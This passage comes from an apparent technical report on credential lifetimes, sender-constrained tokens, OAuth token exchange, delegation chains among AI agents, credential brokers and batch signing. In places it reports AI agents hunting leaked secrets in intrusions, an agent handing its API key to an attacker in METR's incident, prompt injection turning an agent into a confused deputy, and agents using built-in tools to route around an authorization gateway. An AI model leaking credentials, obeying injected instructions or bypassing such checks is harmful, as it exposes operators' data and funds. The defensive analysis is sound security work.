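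Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes is one observed case, not an average. The connection to ARTEX is also a little uncertain, since Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes this case to agentic software in general. But other intrusions were fast too. Google's researchers saw attackers go from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Some attacks by the group behind the ConnectWise intrusion went from first targeting to privileged access in just under three hours.

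A stolen credential in the running example has at least 30 minutes left, so the five-minute and 15-minute intrusions could both finish before it expired. Even a five-minute token renewed halfway through has at least two and a half minutes left, and the agent needed only about 28 seconds to recover from its mistake. An operator therefore can't rely on expiry to stop an attacker who already has a fresh credential. Far shorter lifetimes would multiply the load on the issuer, and an agent might still finish before expiry.

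Expiry would have helped in the time between the leak and the search. Secrets on GitHub tend to stay valid for a long time. Help Net Security reports that GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Deleting a secret from the current version of a file leaves it in the repository's history, because Git keeps old versions. GitGuardian also tested an ARTEX build on a simulated repository with nine planted credentials, some only in old versions or on side branches. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt had not mentioned credentials.

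If the leaked secret had been a one-hour credential, the agent would have had to find it within an hour of its creation. That limit would have made most old leaks useless, but an agent could still have used a credential it found minutes after a developer published it. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in stressing the danger, but its 64% figure is a fairly direct measure of the weakness that expiry removes.

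The case also shows that a thief's access can last as long as the longest-lived secret they can use to get new credentials. Microsoft's identity service normally issues access tokens that last 60 to 90 minutes, so the credential that opened the vault was probably already short-lived. The application's secret was not, and anyone who held it could keep requesting new tokens. For this reason, Microsoft recommends managed identities, according to Infobae. With these, the cloud platform authenticates the application, and developers have no secret to store in the code.

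The contents of the vault raise the same problem. Help Net Security lists secrets, storage keys and keys for AI services among the things the agents took. If those are long-lived, a five-minute intrusion can give the attacker access for years.

### METR's stolen API key

METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, has published an unusually detailed account of a slower theft (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine that held an API key for publicly available models. A flaw in the machine's web application, which an AI had largely written, silently turned off its Google login and left the machine open to the internet for several days.

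An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key, which the agent revealed. The attacker also added an SSH key, which allows remote logins, to be able to return to the machine. Over three weeks, they used the stolen API key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR believes the attacker obtained no sensitive information.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing earlier. Its evaluations use huge volumes of text and often produce odd errors, its internal dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to everyone, and no bill arrived because the credits were free. The developer also offered no spending limit for that kind of key. D was therefore very long, and revocation could not help until METR knew the key had been stolen.

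If the machine had used one-hour credentials, a thief with a copy that had 45 minutes left would have spent about $900 at the theft's average rate of nearly $1,200 an hour. The thief could have spent faster, but the loss from a single copy would almost certainly have been much less than $600,000.

However, this attacker could have asked the agent for each new credential while the application was open. With the SSH key, they could have kept collecting credentials for as long as the machine ran and the key worked. If that was the whole three weeks, shorter lifetimes would have saved almost nothing. They would at least have forced the attacker to keep returning to a machine that METR could inspect, and access would have ended within an hour of METR shutting the machine down. Afterwards, METR shortened the lifetimes of its credentials, reduced permissions, monitored for unusual API use and added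 spending alerts where possible.

A hard spending limit would probably have helped more. If the key had stopped working after $5,000 of use each day, for example, three weeks of use could have cost at most $105,000, even with the attacker still on the machine. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, describes a similar loss at a company of three developers that normally spent about $180 a month. The thief spent about $82,000 in two days. The account rests on one developer's Reddit post, but it suggests that a thief can spend well over $1,000 an hour on AI services even with a small company's key.

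### Binding a token to a key

A thief can use a stolen bearer token until it expires, but can't use a sender-constrained token at all without its private key. OAuth has two standard ways to bind a token to a key.

The first uses mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020), also known as RFC 8705, specifies the method. The workload connects to the issuer with its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer puts a hash of the certificate, a short fingerprint, into the token and signs it. When the workload later presents the token to a receiving service, it must connect with the same certificate, and the service checks that the certificate's hash matches the one in the token. A thief who has only the token lacks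 the private key needed to connect with that certificate, and can't change the hash without invalidating the issuer's signature.

Because the hash covers the whole certificate and not just the key, a token stops working when the workload changes its certificate. In the running example, each workload therefore needs a new certificate and new tokens every 30 minutes. A gateway that ends the encrypted connection adds a complication, because it has to pass the certificate to the service behind it, and that service has to trust the gateway to send the right one.

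DPoP (RFC 9449) instead puts the proof in the request, so the proof can pass through such a gateway. The issuer writes a fingerprint of the workload's public key into the token, and each proof contains the request's type and destination address, the time, a unique label and a hash of the token. The receiving service rejects a proof that is too old or doesn't match the request. Unlike a mutual-TLS connection, the proof doesn't cover the request body, so a malicious gateway could change the body and forward it with a valid proof.

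Protocols for AI agents don't always require sender-constrained tokens. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) found that Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol relies on bearer tokens and short-lived JWTs. The Agent Communication Protocol, developed under the Linux Foundation, accepts bearer tokens and leaves mutual TLS optional. Louck and colleagues list the protocol's dependence on correct configuration as a weakness. An operator who wants sender-constrained tokens with either protocol probably has to require them.

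Neither method helps when the attacker can use the private key from inside the workload. Malicious code running there can open a mutual-TLS connection or request a DPoP proof exactly as the legitimate program does. If the key is in a file or in the workload's memory, the code can often copy it along with the token, and the thief can then use the token elsewhere for the same 30 to 60 minutes as before. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents copying, but malicious code in the workload can still use it.

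If a token is bound to a key that the attacker can't copy, a stolen token becomes useless once the operator removes the attacker from the workload. The exposure window is then D rather than D plus the token's remaining life. With DPoP, an intruder can get around this by having the workload sign proofs with future timestamps and taking them away to use later. Receiving services can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a random value they have just issued.

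In METR's case, binding the credential to a private key that the agent could not reach would have defeated the attacker's first step, because the text the agent revealed would not have worked anywhere else. The attacker could still have used the SSH login to send requests from the machine itself. Binding might also have stopped the theft from Azure Key Vault, but only if the developer had not published the private key in the same repository.

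## Crossing from one zone to another

A workload's credential is usually not enough to get data from another zone. It proves which workload is calling, but the other zone still has to decide what that workload may do there. In a common arrangement, the workload exchanges its credential for one that the other zone signs and that works only for one service and a few actions.

### One request, step by step

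Suppose an AI agent called reader-17 runs in a research zone and needs one dataset, proteins-v3, from a data zone. The data zone has a token service that issues credentials, a gateway at its border and a dataset service behind the gateway.

To prove its identity, the agent first gets a one-hour token from its own zone's issuer, with the data zone's token service as the audience. It then presents the token to that service, with proof that it holds the matching private key. The service checks the token's signature, expiry and audience, and the proof.

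The next step is to decide whether policy allows the request. The token service often passes this decision to a separate policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent, which compares the caller's name, the resource and the action with written rules. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (Avirneni, 2025) includes a sample policy that lets one deployment job write to one storage bucket and denies every other request by default. A similar rule here would let reader-17 read proteins-v3.

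If the policy allows the request, the token service exchanges the agent's token for a new one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the procedure, also known as RFC 8693. The agent sends its current token, the name of the service it wants to reach and the scope it wants. In simplified form, with clock times where real tokens count seconds, the token before the exchange might contain:

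```
{
  "iss": "research-issuer",
  "sub": "research.example/reader-17",
  "aud": "data-token-service",
  "iat": "10:00",
  "exp": "11:00",
  "cnf": "fingerprint of reader-17's key"
}
```

The token after the exchange might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "data-token-service",
  "sub": "research.example/reader-17",
  "aud": "dataset-service",
  "scope": "read:proteins-v3",
  "iat": "10:20",
  "exp": "10:25",
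  "cnf": "fingerprint of reader-17's key"
}
```

The labels stand for issuer, subject, audience, time of issue, expiry and the key that the holder must prove it has. Both tokens name the same agent and key. But the data zone signed the second token, only the dataset service should accept it, and it permits one action on one dataset for five minutes.

The agent now sends its read request to the gateway with the new token. The gateway verifies the signature, expiry and proof, and checks that the audience is a service behind it. It rejects tokens from the research zone's issuer, so the agent can't skip the exchange. The dataset service repeats these checks and then compares the scope with the request. If reader-17 requests a different dataset or tries to delete this one, the service refuses. Repeating the checks adds little overhead and protects the service from callers inside the data zone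 that reach it without passing through the gateway.

### Audience, scope and lifetime

An agent can name several services and several scopes in one exchange request. Jones and colleagues define the result as every requested scope at every requested service. Suppose an agent needs to read datasets and write checkpoints. If it requests "read" and "write" at both the dataset service and the checkpoint service, it gets four permissions instead of the two it needs, and one of the extra permissions lets it overwrite datasets. The agent can avoid this by making a separate exchange request for each service.

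Separate tokens mean more work for the token service. If each of the 10,000 workloads in the running example held a five-minute token for each of three services and renewed each token halfway through its lifetime, the token service would handle 200 exchanges a second, compared with five or six signatures a second at the research zone's issuer. An operator could reduce the load by letting workloads request tokens only when they need them.

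The exchange does not link the two tokens. If the research zone revokes the agent's first token at 10:21, the second still works until 10:25 unless the operator has built a way to pass on the revocation. Jones and colleagues leave that mechanism to individual implementations. They also expect that a token service will typically not issue a refresh token (a credential for getting further access tokens) when one temporary credential replaces another. A refresh token could let the agent keep its access after the original credential had expired.

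The standard lets operators decide whether callers must authenticate when they request an exchange. If callers don't have to, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others, including tokens for services the stolen one couldn't reach. In the example, reader-17 must prove that it holds its key, so a copied token is useless at the token service.

### Trust between issuers

The first check works only if the data zone already has the research issuer's public keys. With SPIFFE federation, each zone publishes its trust bundle at a web address and the other zone downloads it regularly, so routine key rotation needs no manual work. The first download needs more protection, because an attacker who substituted their own bundle then could issue identities that the data zone would accept. The operator has to authenticate the address with an ordinary website certificate or copy the first bundle by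 hand.

Federation can be one-way, so the data zone can accept research identities without the research zone accepting any in return. Federation alone grants no access, since the policy engine still decides what each foreign name may do. Avirneni describes the same arrangement between companies' clouds, where a software build job on GitHub requests credentials from a broker in AWS or Google Cloud.

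A thief with the research issuer's signing key can forge credentials for any name in the research zone but none in the data zone, because a correctly configured receiver uses each bundle only for its own trust domain. Suppose the data zone's policies let 40 of the 10,000 research workloads read one dataset each. The thief can impersonate all 40 and read up to 40 datasets. A policy that let any research workload read any dataset would let the thief read every dataset, so the receiving zone's policies largely determine how much damage a thief can do with a foreign issuer's key.

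The data zone can respond by deleting the research bundle. This blocks further exchanges by the thief, but it also blocks every legitimate research workload until the research zone has a new key. Tokens from earlier exchanges remain valid for up to five minutes because the data zone signed them itself. Theft of the data zone's signing key would be much worse, since the dataset service accepts anything signed with that key.

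### AIStore's signed redirects

AIStore, NVIDIA's storage software for large datasets, splits these checks differently. In July 2026 NVIDIA described a design in which a diskless gateway authorises each read, and the storage nodes that hold the data send it straight to the client. This keeps large transfers off the gateways.

To read an object, a training job sends its request and user token to a gateway. The gateway checks the token and whether the user may read the object's bucket (a named collection of objects), and finds the storage node that holds the object. It then signs a short envelope and redirects the job to that node. The job sends the node the envelope, and the node verifies the gateway's signature and returns the object. The node does not recheck the user token or the bucket's permissions.

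The storage node must be reachable from the public network so that redirected clients can connect. It therefore checks every request for an envelope first, whatever network the request came from. It rejects any request that came over the public network without an envelope. The node identifies the network by the listener that accepted the connection, which a caller can't forge, unlike a header.

In version 4, all nodes in the cluster shared one secret key, so any compromised node could have forged messages from any other. In version 5, each node generates its own key pair whenever it starts and keeps the private key only in memory. Nodes get each other's public keys from the cluster map, a list of current members that every node holds. After a quick restart, a node may already be signing with its new key while others still have the old map, and they reject its messages until the new map arrives.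 NVIDIA chose not to treat an invalid signature like a missing one during this period, because an attacker could exploit the exception.

The envelope covers the request's method and path, the sender, the map version, the content length and a nonce, a value meant for one use. Nodes do not yet reject repeated nonces (NVIDIA lists this as future work), and the signed fields include no expiry time, so someone who copies a redirect may be able to reuse it. The signature does not cover the query string or the body, so a client could change those after the gateway has approved the request. When NVIDIA published the description, version 5.0 distributed the keys but had signing switched off, and NVIDIA planned to let operators enable it in 5.1.

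A compromised gateway in AIStore could sign a redirect for any object, and the storage nodes would accept it because they don't repeat the permission check. In the earlier example, the dataset service would still have compared the request with the token's scope. AIStore omits that second check to keep its storage nodes simpler.

NVIDIA also describes two faults that came from translating requests between interfaces. AIStore accepts commands in the format of Amazon's S3 storage service, including one that lists unfinished uploads. The gateway forwarded this command to the storage nodes without a signature, because the code recognised only one of the two internal networks. The nodes correctly rejected it, but the gateway treated the rejections as empty results and reported no uploads to the client when there were three. The other fault involved a command to delete many objects. It carried their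 names in the body of the request, but the usual check covered only names in the address. NVIDIA fixed both faults. The first is particularly relevant to AI workloads, because a rejected request could leave a training job without part of its data, and the job might not detect the loss.

### Chains of agents

So far reader-17 has acted for itself. More often a person gives a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another. Suppose Alice asks an agent called planner-4 for a report, and planner-4 asks reader-17 to fetch the data. The dataset service may need to identify all three.

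Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways to handle this. With impersonation, the token names only Alice, and the service can't tell the agent's requests from hers. With delegation, the token names Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor:

```
"sub": "alice",
"act": {
  "sub": "reader-17",
  "act": { "sub": "planner-4" }
}
```

The outer "act" entry is the current actor, and the inner one is the agent that passed on the task. To get such a token, an agent sends two tokens to the token service, one for the person and one for itself. The service's policy determines whether the new token names both the person and the agent.

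Implementations differ on which party a token names as its subject and which as its actor. In Red Hat's demonstration, a proxy in front of the agent service exchanges Alice's login token, so the agent's code never handles the exchange. The new token has the agent, "summarizer-tech", as its subject and Alice as its actor, the reverse of the usual roles. Red Hat's own services interpret it correctly, but another company's service might treat the agent as the source of authority and Alice as acting on its behalf. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft from April, criticizes such inconsistencies between deployments and proposes that the subject always be the party that gave the authority and the actor always be the party using it.

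An agent can't narrow a signed JWT on its own. Suppose reader-17 has a JWT for 20 datasets and wants to let a helper read one of them. Deleting the other 19 from the token would invalidate the issuer's signature. Reader-17 can either hand over the full token, which gives the helper too much access, or ask the token service for a narrower one. Requesting a narrower token is safe but requires a connection to the token service every time an agent passes on part of its work.

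Transaction tokens, defined in an IETF draft, carry the original user's identity from service to service within one trust domain, so the last service in a chain can still identify who started it. According to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), the version for AI agents has no rules for narrowing the scope at each step and does not cover chains that cross into another trust domain.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow

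Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, let any holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. They use HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a secret key and a message. The issuer computes the first tag from its secret key K and the token's identifier:

t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

To add a restriction, such as "only proteins-v3", the holder uses the current tag as the key for the next one:

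t₁ = HMAC(t₀, restriction).

The holder passes on the token, the restriction and t₁, but not t₀. The recipient can add more restrictions in the same way, but can't remove one, because that would require t₀, which can't be computed from t₁. The receiving service checks the token by recomputing the whole sequence from K, the issuer's secret. Prakash points out that every service that checks macaroons could therefore also forge them. Macaroons are a poor fit for two zones that don't fully trust each other.

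Biscuit, a newer token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Each holder can append a signed block that restricts the token further, and any service with the issuer's public key can check the token. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit and adds agent identities and rules for sending the tokens over common agent protocols. In Prakash's example, a person's system signs the first block, which allows search and email, with a budget of 500 cents, at most three delegations and a 30-minute lifetime. The first agent appends a block that allows a second agent only to search, with a budget of 100 cents. If the second agent tries to send an email, the check fails.

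| Token | Who can narrow it | What a service needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed JWT | The issuer, through a new token | The issuer's public key |
| Macaroon | Any holder | The issuer's secret key |
| Biscuit or AIP chain | Any holder | The issuer's public key |

Prakash measured AIP's overhead on a single laptop-class machine. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond to check. In ten runs with two agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds. The overhead was small, but the tests did not include a network between data centres or sustained load.

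The security results are weaker evidence. Prakash ran six scripted attacks 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six attacks. The two they missed were a delegation beyond the permitted depth and a delegation without a stated reason, and both break rules that AIP introduces. An attacker could also satisfy the rule requiring a reason by making one up.

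An AIP budget limits each token separately, and the protocol keeps no running total. The first agent above could give ten helpers 100 cents each, and all ten tokens would pass even though they add up to twice the original budget, so the system that runs the agents has to track total spending. Prakash's claim that OAuth token exchange leaves no record of the original chain of authority is too strong, because the nested "act" entries can record one. He is right that the holder can't narrow such a token alone.

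An offline check of such a token won't detect a revocation, so AIP relies mainly on lifetimes of under an hour. A similar proposal, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), uses online checks instead. For example, a user gives a travel agent a budget of $5,000, the agent gives a flight-booking agent $1,500 of it, and the airline confirms online that nobody has revoked either grant. The user can stop the whole chain by cancelling the first grant. Subramanian and Sengupta think the extra delay from online checks is usually acceptable. They also note that deciding whether one grant is narrower than another depends on the service, which is easy for a budget but may be hard for database queries.

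### The state of the IETF drafts

Token exchange is an established standard, but most of the newer work on workloads and agents is still in draft. The IETF working group page *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven active drafts in June 2026, including the architecture, a format for workload names, and methods for authenticating with mutual TLS and with signed web requests. The credentials draft by Campbell and colleagues has a new revision, dated October 2026, that expires in May 2027 unless a later version replaces it.

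*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes combining WIMSE and OAuth for AI agents and defines no new protocol. Prakash found the placeholder "TODO Security" in an early version. McGuinness's actor profile is an individual submission, so no working group had adopted it when it appeared. Operators who build on these drafts now should expect names and formats to change, but RFC 8693, mutual TLS and DPoP are stable.

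Practice may be further behind than the standards. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to call tools. The protocol has since gained an optional authorization method based on OAuth.

### Tokens in the workload or in a broker

After a token exchange, reader-17 holds a credential that an attacker could use or perhaps steal. The alternative is a credential broker, a service that sits between workloads and the resources they access. The term covers different designs. Avirneni's broker checks policy, then gives the workload a short-lived credential, much like the token service above. In the stricter design, the broker keeps the credential and makes the call itself.

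As with the sandboxed agents described earlier, the workload then has no credential to steal. The broker can also inspect each request and enforce rules that a cloud provider's permissions may not be able to express, such as refusing payments to unknown accounts. But a broker outage stops all the workloads behind it, and a broker that relayed every dataset to 10,000 workloads would need enormous bandwidth. AIStore's redirects avoid the bandwidth problem by sending only the approval through the gateway.

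*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) builds a strict broker for changes to cloud infrastructure. An agent can propose a change, such as opening a firewall port, but has no credential to carry it out. A separate admission service reviews the proposal and signs a certificate for that exact change. The broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has used or revoked the certificate, and that the infrastructure has not changed since the review. It then obtains a credential limited to the task, makes the change and records the result. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 15 minutes on AWS, the shortest AWS allows.

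In 5,000 trials for each configuration, the broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change. Without the broker, the changes took about 12.5 and 85 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from looking up the current state of the infrastructure and obtaining the credential, while checking signatures and matching requests took less than a third of a millisecond. The broker handled at most 820 requests a second on Kubernetes and 240 on AWS, where the provider's own limits restricted it. If each of the 10,000 workloads made one request a second, the load would be about 12 times the Kubernetes maximum. He and Yu therefore recommend the design for rare, high-risk changes, and it would be unsuitable for ordinary dataset reads.

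The evaluation also included nine kinds of fault and attack, each run 1,000 times, and the broker blocked every one. The broker had a specific check for most of these, such as a reused certificate or a mismatched request, so the result is better evidence that the checks work than that they cover every kind of fault or attack. After a revocation, the broker took up to 5.2 seconds to start refusing requests. The guarantee also assumes that no agent has another credential that can make changes. If the admission service wrongly approves a harmful change, the broker will carry it out.

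Agents may also have tools that bypass the broker. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine, approves or rejects each tool call, and adds stored secrets only after approval. In tests with two agent systems that still had their built-in file, shell and web tools, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. An operator therefore has to disable the overlapping tools or block every network route except the one through the broker.

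### The confused deputy

A broker with broad rights can become a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged caller tricks into misusing its authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory that contained a billing file. A user with no access to that file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

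Suppose the data zone has a broker that can read all 500 of its datasets, and a prompt injection takes control of reader-17. The agent asks the broker for a payroll dataset. If the broker checks only that reader-17 is a known agent, it will fetch the data with its own credential. The dataset service accepts the request, because the broker's credential is genuine and covers every dataset. The attacker hasn't stolen or forged anything. (A later section describes an over-privileged connector in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.)

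Token exchange is a good remedy because the broker can trade the caller's token for one that covers only what the caller may read, instead of using its own broad credential. Jones and colleagues describe a nearly identical case, in which a service receives a request and exchanges the caller's token before contacting a second service. The dataset service can then identify reader-17 as the caller and deny access to the payroll data. A Biscuit-style token has a similar effect, because the permission is sent with the request and the broker needs few rights of its own.

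Both remedies depend on the broker knowing who is asking. Kodathala's gateway requires a signature on every message from a user and links each tool call to the latest verified message. Text in a document may appear to come from the owner, but it has no valid signature. To test the system, Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios, five times each. Among the models that completed all eight, the share of scenarios in which a model never attempted the dangerous action ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway, none of the attempts succeeded. Kodathala acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the policy denied the dangerous tools to the non-owner who was asking. The variation between models is more useful, because it suggests that an operator can't rely on the model to refuse.

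Kodathala compared his full design with rival designs on nine scenarios from an earlier study of agent failures. The full design blocked all nine. A version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four. In the other five, someone impersonated the owner and used a tool that the owner could legitimately use, so the difference shows the effect of checking identity. A version with only delegation tokens, in the style of AIP, blocked none, though Kodathala notes that such tokens are meant to work with a separate policy engine. He rebuilt the rival designs himself, so the figures compare types of check, not the original products.

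Identity checks don't stop an injected instruction that stays within the user's permissions, as with the salesperson's agent in AWS's example. If Alice is allowed to read the payroll data, a hidden instruction in a document she asks reader-17 to summarise can make the agent fetch that data in her name. Only narrower limits on the task can prevent this, such as a token for the one document Alice mentioned or a list of approved destinations for the data.

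Kodathala tested a limit of this kind on simulated banking tasks, using a gateway that allowed payments only to known recipients. The gateway blocked all seven harmful calls that two models made under attack. But it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and each model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. No attack succeeded even without the gateway, so in this small test (20 pairs of tasks and attacks per condition), the limit reduced usefulness without reducing successful attacks.

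## Credentials issued or signed in batches

Every renewal and token exchange described so far requires a message to an issuer and a separate signature. Two batching techniques can reduce these requirements, and an operator can use either without the other. Batch issuance gives a workload many short-lived credentials at once, which it uses one after another, so it contacts the issuer less often. Batch signing reduces the number of signatures by letting the issuer cover the credentials of many workloads with a single signature.

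The best-developed examples of batch issuance and signing come from cars, phone wallets and websites. No AI operator appears to have reported using these methods for training jobs, inference services or agents, so applying them to the 10,000 workloads in the running example is an extrapolation.

### Years of certificates for a car

In vehicle-to-vehicle safety systems, each car broadcasts its position and speed up to ten times a second. It signs the messages so that nearby cars can rely on them to warn their drivers. A car would be easy to track if it always used the same certificate, so each car needs many certificates, but most cars can't contact an issuer often. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a system (SCMS) that a group of carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation to deal with both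 problems.

An SCMS certificate for these broadcasts lasts one week. A car has at least 20 valid certificates at a time, switches between them, and can store enough for one to three years. At 20 a week, it needs 1,040 certificates for one year or 3,120 for three. An earlier trial gave each certificate its own five-minute period, which took 105,120 certificates a year. The average commuter drives for less than an hour a day, so more than 95% would have gone unused, and Brecht and colleagues considered the storage too expensive. A drawback of their weekly design is that someone who takes over one car can pose as 20 cars.

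The car doesn't have to upload thousands of public keys to get these certificates. It uses a method called butterfly keys, based on elliptic curves. Multiplying a fixed point G on the curve by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. The car picks a secret number a and sends the issuer A = aG, together with a function f that turns a certificate's number into a random-looking value. For certificate i, the issuer adds a random number cᵢ of its own and certifies the public key

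A + f(i)G + cᵢG.

The issuer sends the certificate and cᵢ to the car, which computes the matching private key:

a + f(i) + cᵢ.

The issuer can prepare years of certificates from one short request, but it can't use them because it never learns *a*. In SCMS, separate organisations share the issuer's work so that none of them can track a car alone. The car downloads the certificates in weekly files when it has a connection and can resume an interrupted download.

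When a car misbehaves, for example by broadcasting a position three metres off, other cars report it. If an investigation confirms the problem, a central authority revokes all of the car's remaining certificates. Listing them one by one would be unwieldy because, at 8 bytes per certificate, the list would take about 250 MB for 10,000 cars with full three-year supplies.

SCMS therefore puts a label in each certificate and derives the labels from two secret seeds per car. Each week's seeds are hashes of the previous week's. To revoke a car, the authority publishes its two current seeds. Any receiver can hash them to work out the labels for this week and all later ones, but can't compute earlier labels to identify the car's past messages. A list of 10,000 revoked cars takes about 400 KB, however many certificates each car has left. The issuer also refuses to give revoked cars new batches.

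The seeds keep a car anonymous until its credentials are revoked. AI operators want to know which workload sent each request, so they could instead put a plain series number in every credential of a batch and use that number to revoke the batch.

More recent vehicle research also uses large batches. In *SALT-V* (2025), a vehicle typically generates 1,000 key pairs and stores all the private keys with their certificates. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) proposes a version of SCMS's request process that uses post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Butterfly keys need such a replacement because a large enough quantum computer could recover the private key a from the public key A.

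### Batches in phone wallets

Phone wallets for digital identity documents use batches mainly for privacy. *OpenID for Verifiable Credential Issuance 1.0* (Lodderstedt, Yasuda and colleagues, 2025) lets a wallet request several credentials at once, all with the same format and facts about the holder. Each credential should have a different key so that two shops, for example, can't compare the credentials they received and discover that they share a customer.

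A wallet can attest to all the keys in one signed statement. According to iGrant.io's *Batch and multi-key issuance*, the issuer binds one credential to each key, up to its own limit. If the statement covers 30 keys and the limit is 20, the wallet gets 20 credentials. The other ten keys go unused because the statement works only once.

A batch provides the privacy benefit even if all its credentials cover the same period. If 24 credentials expire at the same moment, a thief who steals the whole batch can use them for no longer than a single credential. To get a day's supply of hourly credentials, an operator would have to give each one its own start and expiry time.

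### Automatic renewal for websites

Websites can order a series of short-lived certificates without storing them in advance. *RFC 8739*, by Sheffer, Lopez and colleagues, adds this option to ACME, the protocol that Let's Encrypt and other issuers use to automate website certificates. The site proves once that it controls its domain name and orders certificates until a chosen end date. The issuer publishes each new certificate at a fixed address, always for the same public key, until the order ends or the site cancels it. The issuer normally publishes at most one certificate ahead of time, so a thief can't collect a month's supply at once.

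A thief who has the private key can keep using a published certificate until it expires, even if the site cancels the order, because the issuer cannot revoke a certificate from such a series. The issuer must also publish each new certificate by the time the current one is halfway through its life. In the standard's worked example, certificates nominally last four days, but the site has asked for start dates three days early to allow for visitors with slow clocks. The issuer publishes the second certificate on 11 January, and it expires on 18 January. If the site cancels the order just after publication, the thief can still use that certificate for almost seven days. With one-hour certificates published half an hour early, the thief would have at most 90 minutes.

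Ordering certificates too early creates another risk. If an order starts next month, the issuer may publish the first certificate today. A thief who copies it and the private key can use them once the start date arrives, even if the site cancels the order. Sheffer and colleagues therefore recommend placing orders close to their start date. They also want issuers to set a minimum lifetime so that an attacker can't overload them by ordering one-second certificates.

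This arrangement could suit an AI workload that can receive data from outside its zone but can't easily send any. After the first order, the workload sends nothing, and the new certificates aren't secret, so any server can pass them on. However, the workload keeps one key for the whole series, whereas Campbell and colleagues recommend a fresh key for each credential. A thief who copies the key once can use every new certificate they can fetch until the operator cancels the order.

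### One signature for 4,096 credentials

Batch signing usually relies on a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. Each hash here is 32 bytes long, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same one. To sign 4,096 credentials together, the issuer takes four steps:

1. It hashes each credential, which gives 4,096 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2,048.
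3. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The number halves each time, so the issuer goes from 4,096 to one in 12 rounds.
4. It signs the root.

The issuer computes 8,191 hashes, which takes a modern processor a few milliseconds, and signs only the root of the resulting tree. Each workload receives its own credential, the signed root, and a proof that the credential is in the tree.

A batch of eight, numbered 0 to 7, is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose a workload presents credential 5. The receiving service can compute that credential's hash, h5, itself. The proof supplies the three hashes it lacks: h4, the joint hash of 6 and 7, and the joint hash of 0 to 3. The service then computes:

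```
h45   = hash(h4, h5)
h4567 = hash(h45, h67)
root  = hash(h0123, h4567)
```

If the result equals the signed root, credential 5 was in the batch. Changing any part of the credential would change every hash above it, including the root.

The proof contains one 32-byte hash for each round. A batch of eight credentials needs three hashes, and a batch of 4,096 needs 12, which take up 12 × 32 = 384 bytes. Doubling the batch adds one hash, or 32 bytes, to the proof.

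Batch signing makes each credential larger if the signature is sent with it. Common signatures today can be as small as 64 bytes, and a 384-byte proof would bring the total to 448 bytes. In return, the issuer signs less often. Hardware that protects a signing key can be slow, but this matters little when one signature covers a whole batch, according to slides on transparency.dev.

Batch signing makes credentials smaller only if signatures are large and receiving services already have the signed root. Signatures from ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum method, are 2,420 bytes. A service that has already obtained the root and checked its signature needs only a 384-byte proof with each credential, which is about 84% smaller than a signature.

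### The wait for a batch to fill

The issuer can't build the tree until it has every credential in the batch. In the running example, it receives 20,000 requests an hour, so a batch of 4,096 takes a little over 12 minutes to fill. The table shows the effect of collecting requests for different lengths of time.

| Time to collect a batch | Credentials in it | Size of each proof | Average wait | Signatures an hour |
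|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | About 6 | 96 bytes | Half a second | 3,600 |
| 1 minute | About 333 | 288 bytes | 30 seconds | 60 |
| 12 minutes 17 seconds | 4,096 | 384 bytes | 6 minutes | About 5 |
| 1 hour | 20,000 | 480 bytes | 30 minutes | 1 |

A workload renewing its credential has 30 minutes before the old one expires, so it can wait six minutes for the batch, though this leaves less time to retry after a fault. A new workload has no credential and can't cross into the other zone until the batch is ready, which could take longer than the entire job of a short-lived inference instance.

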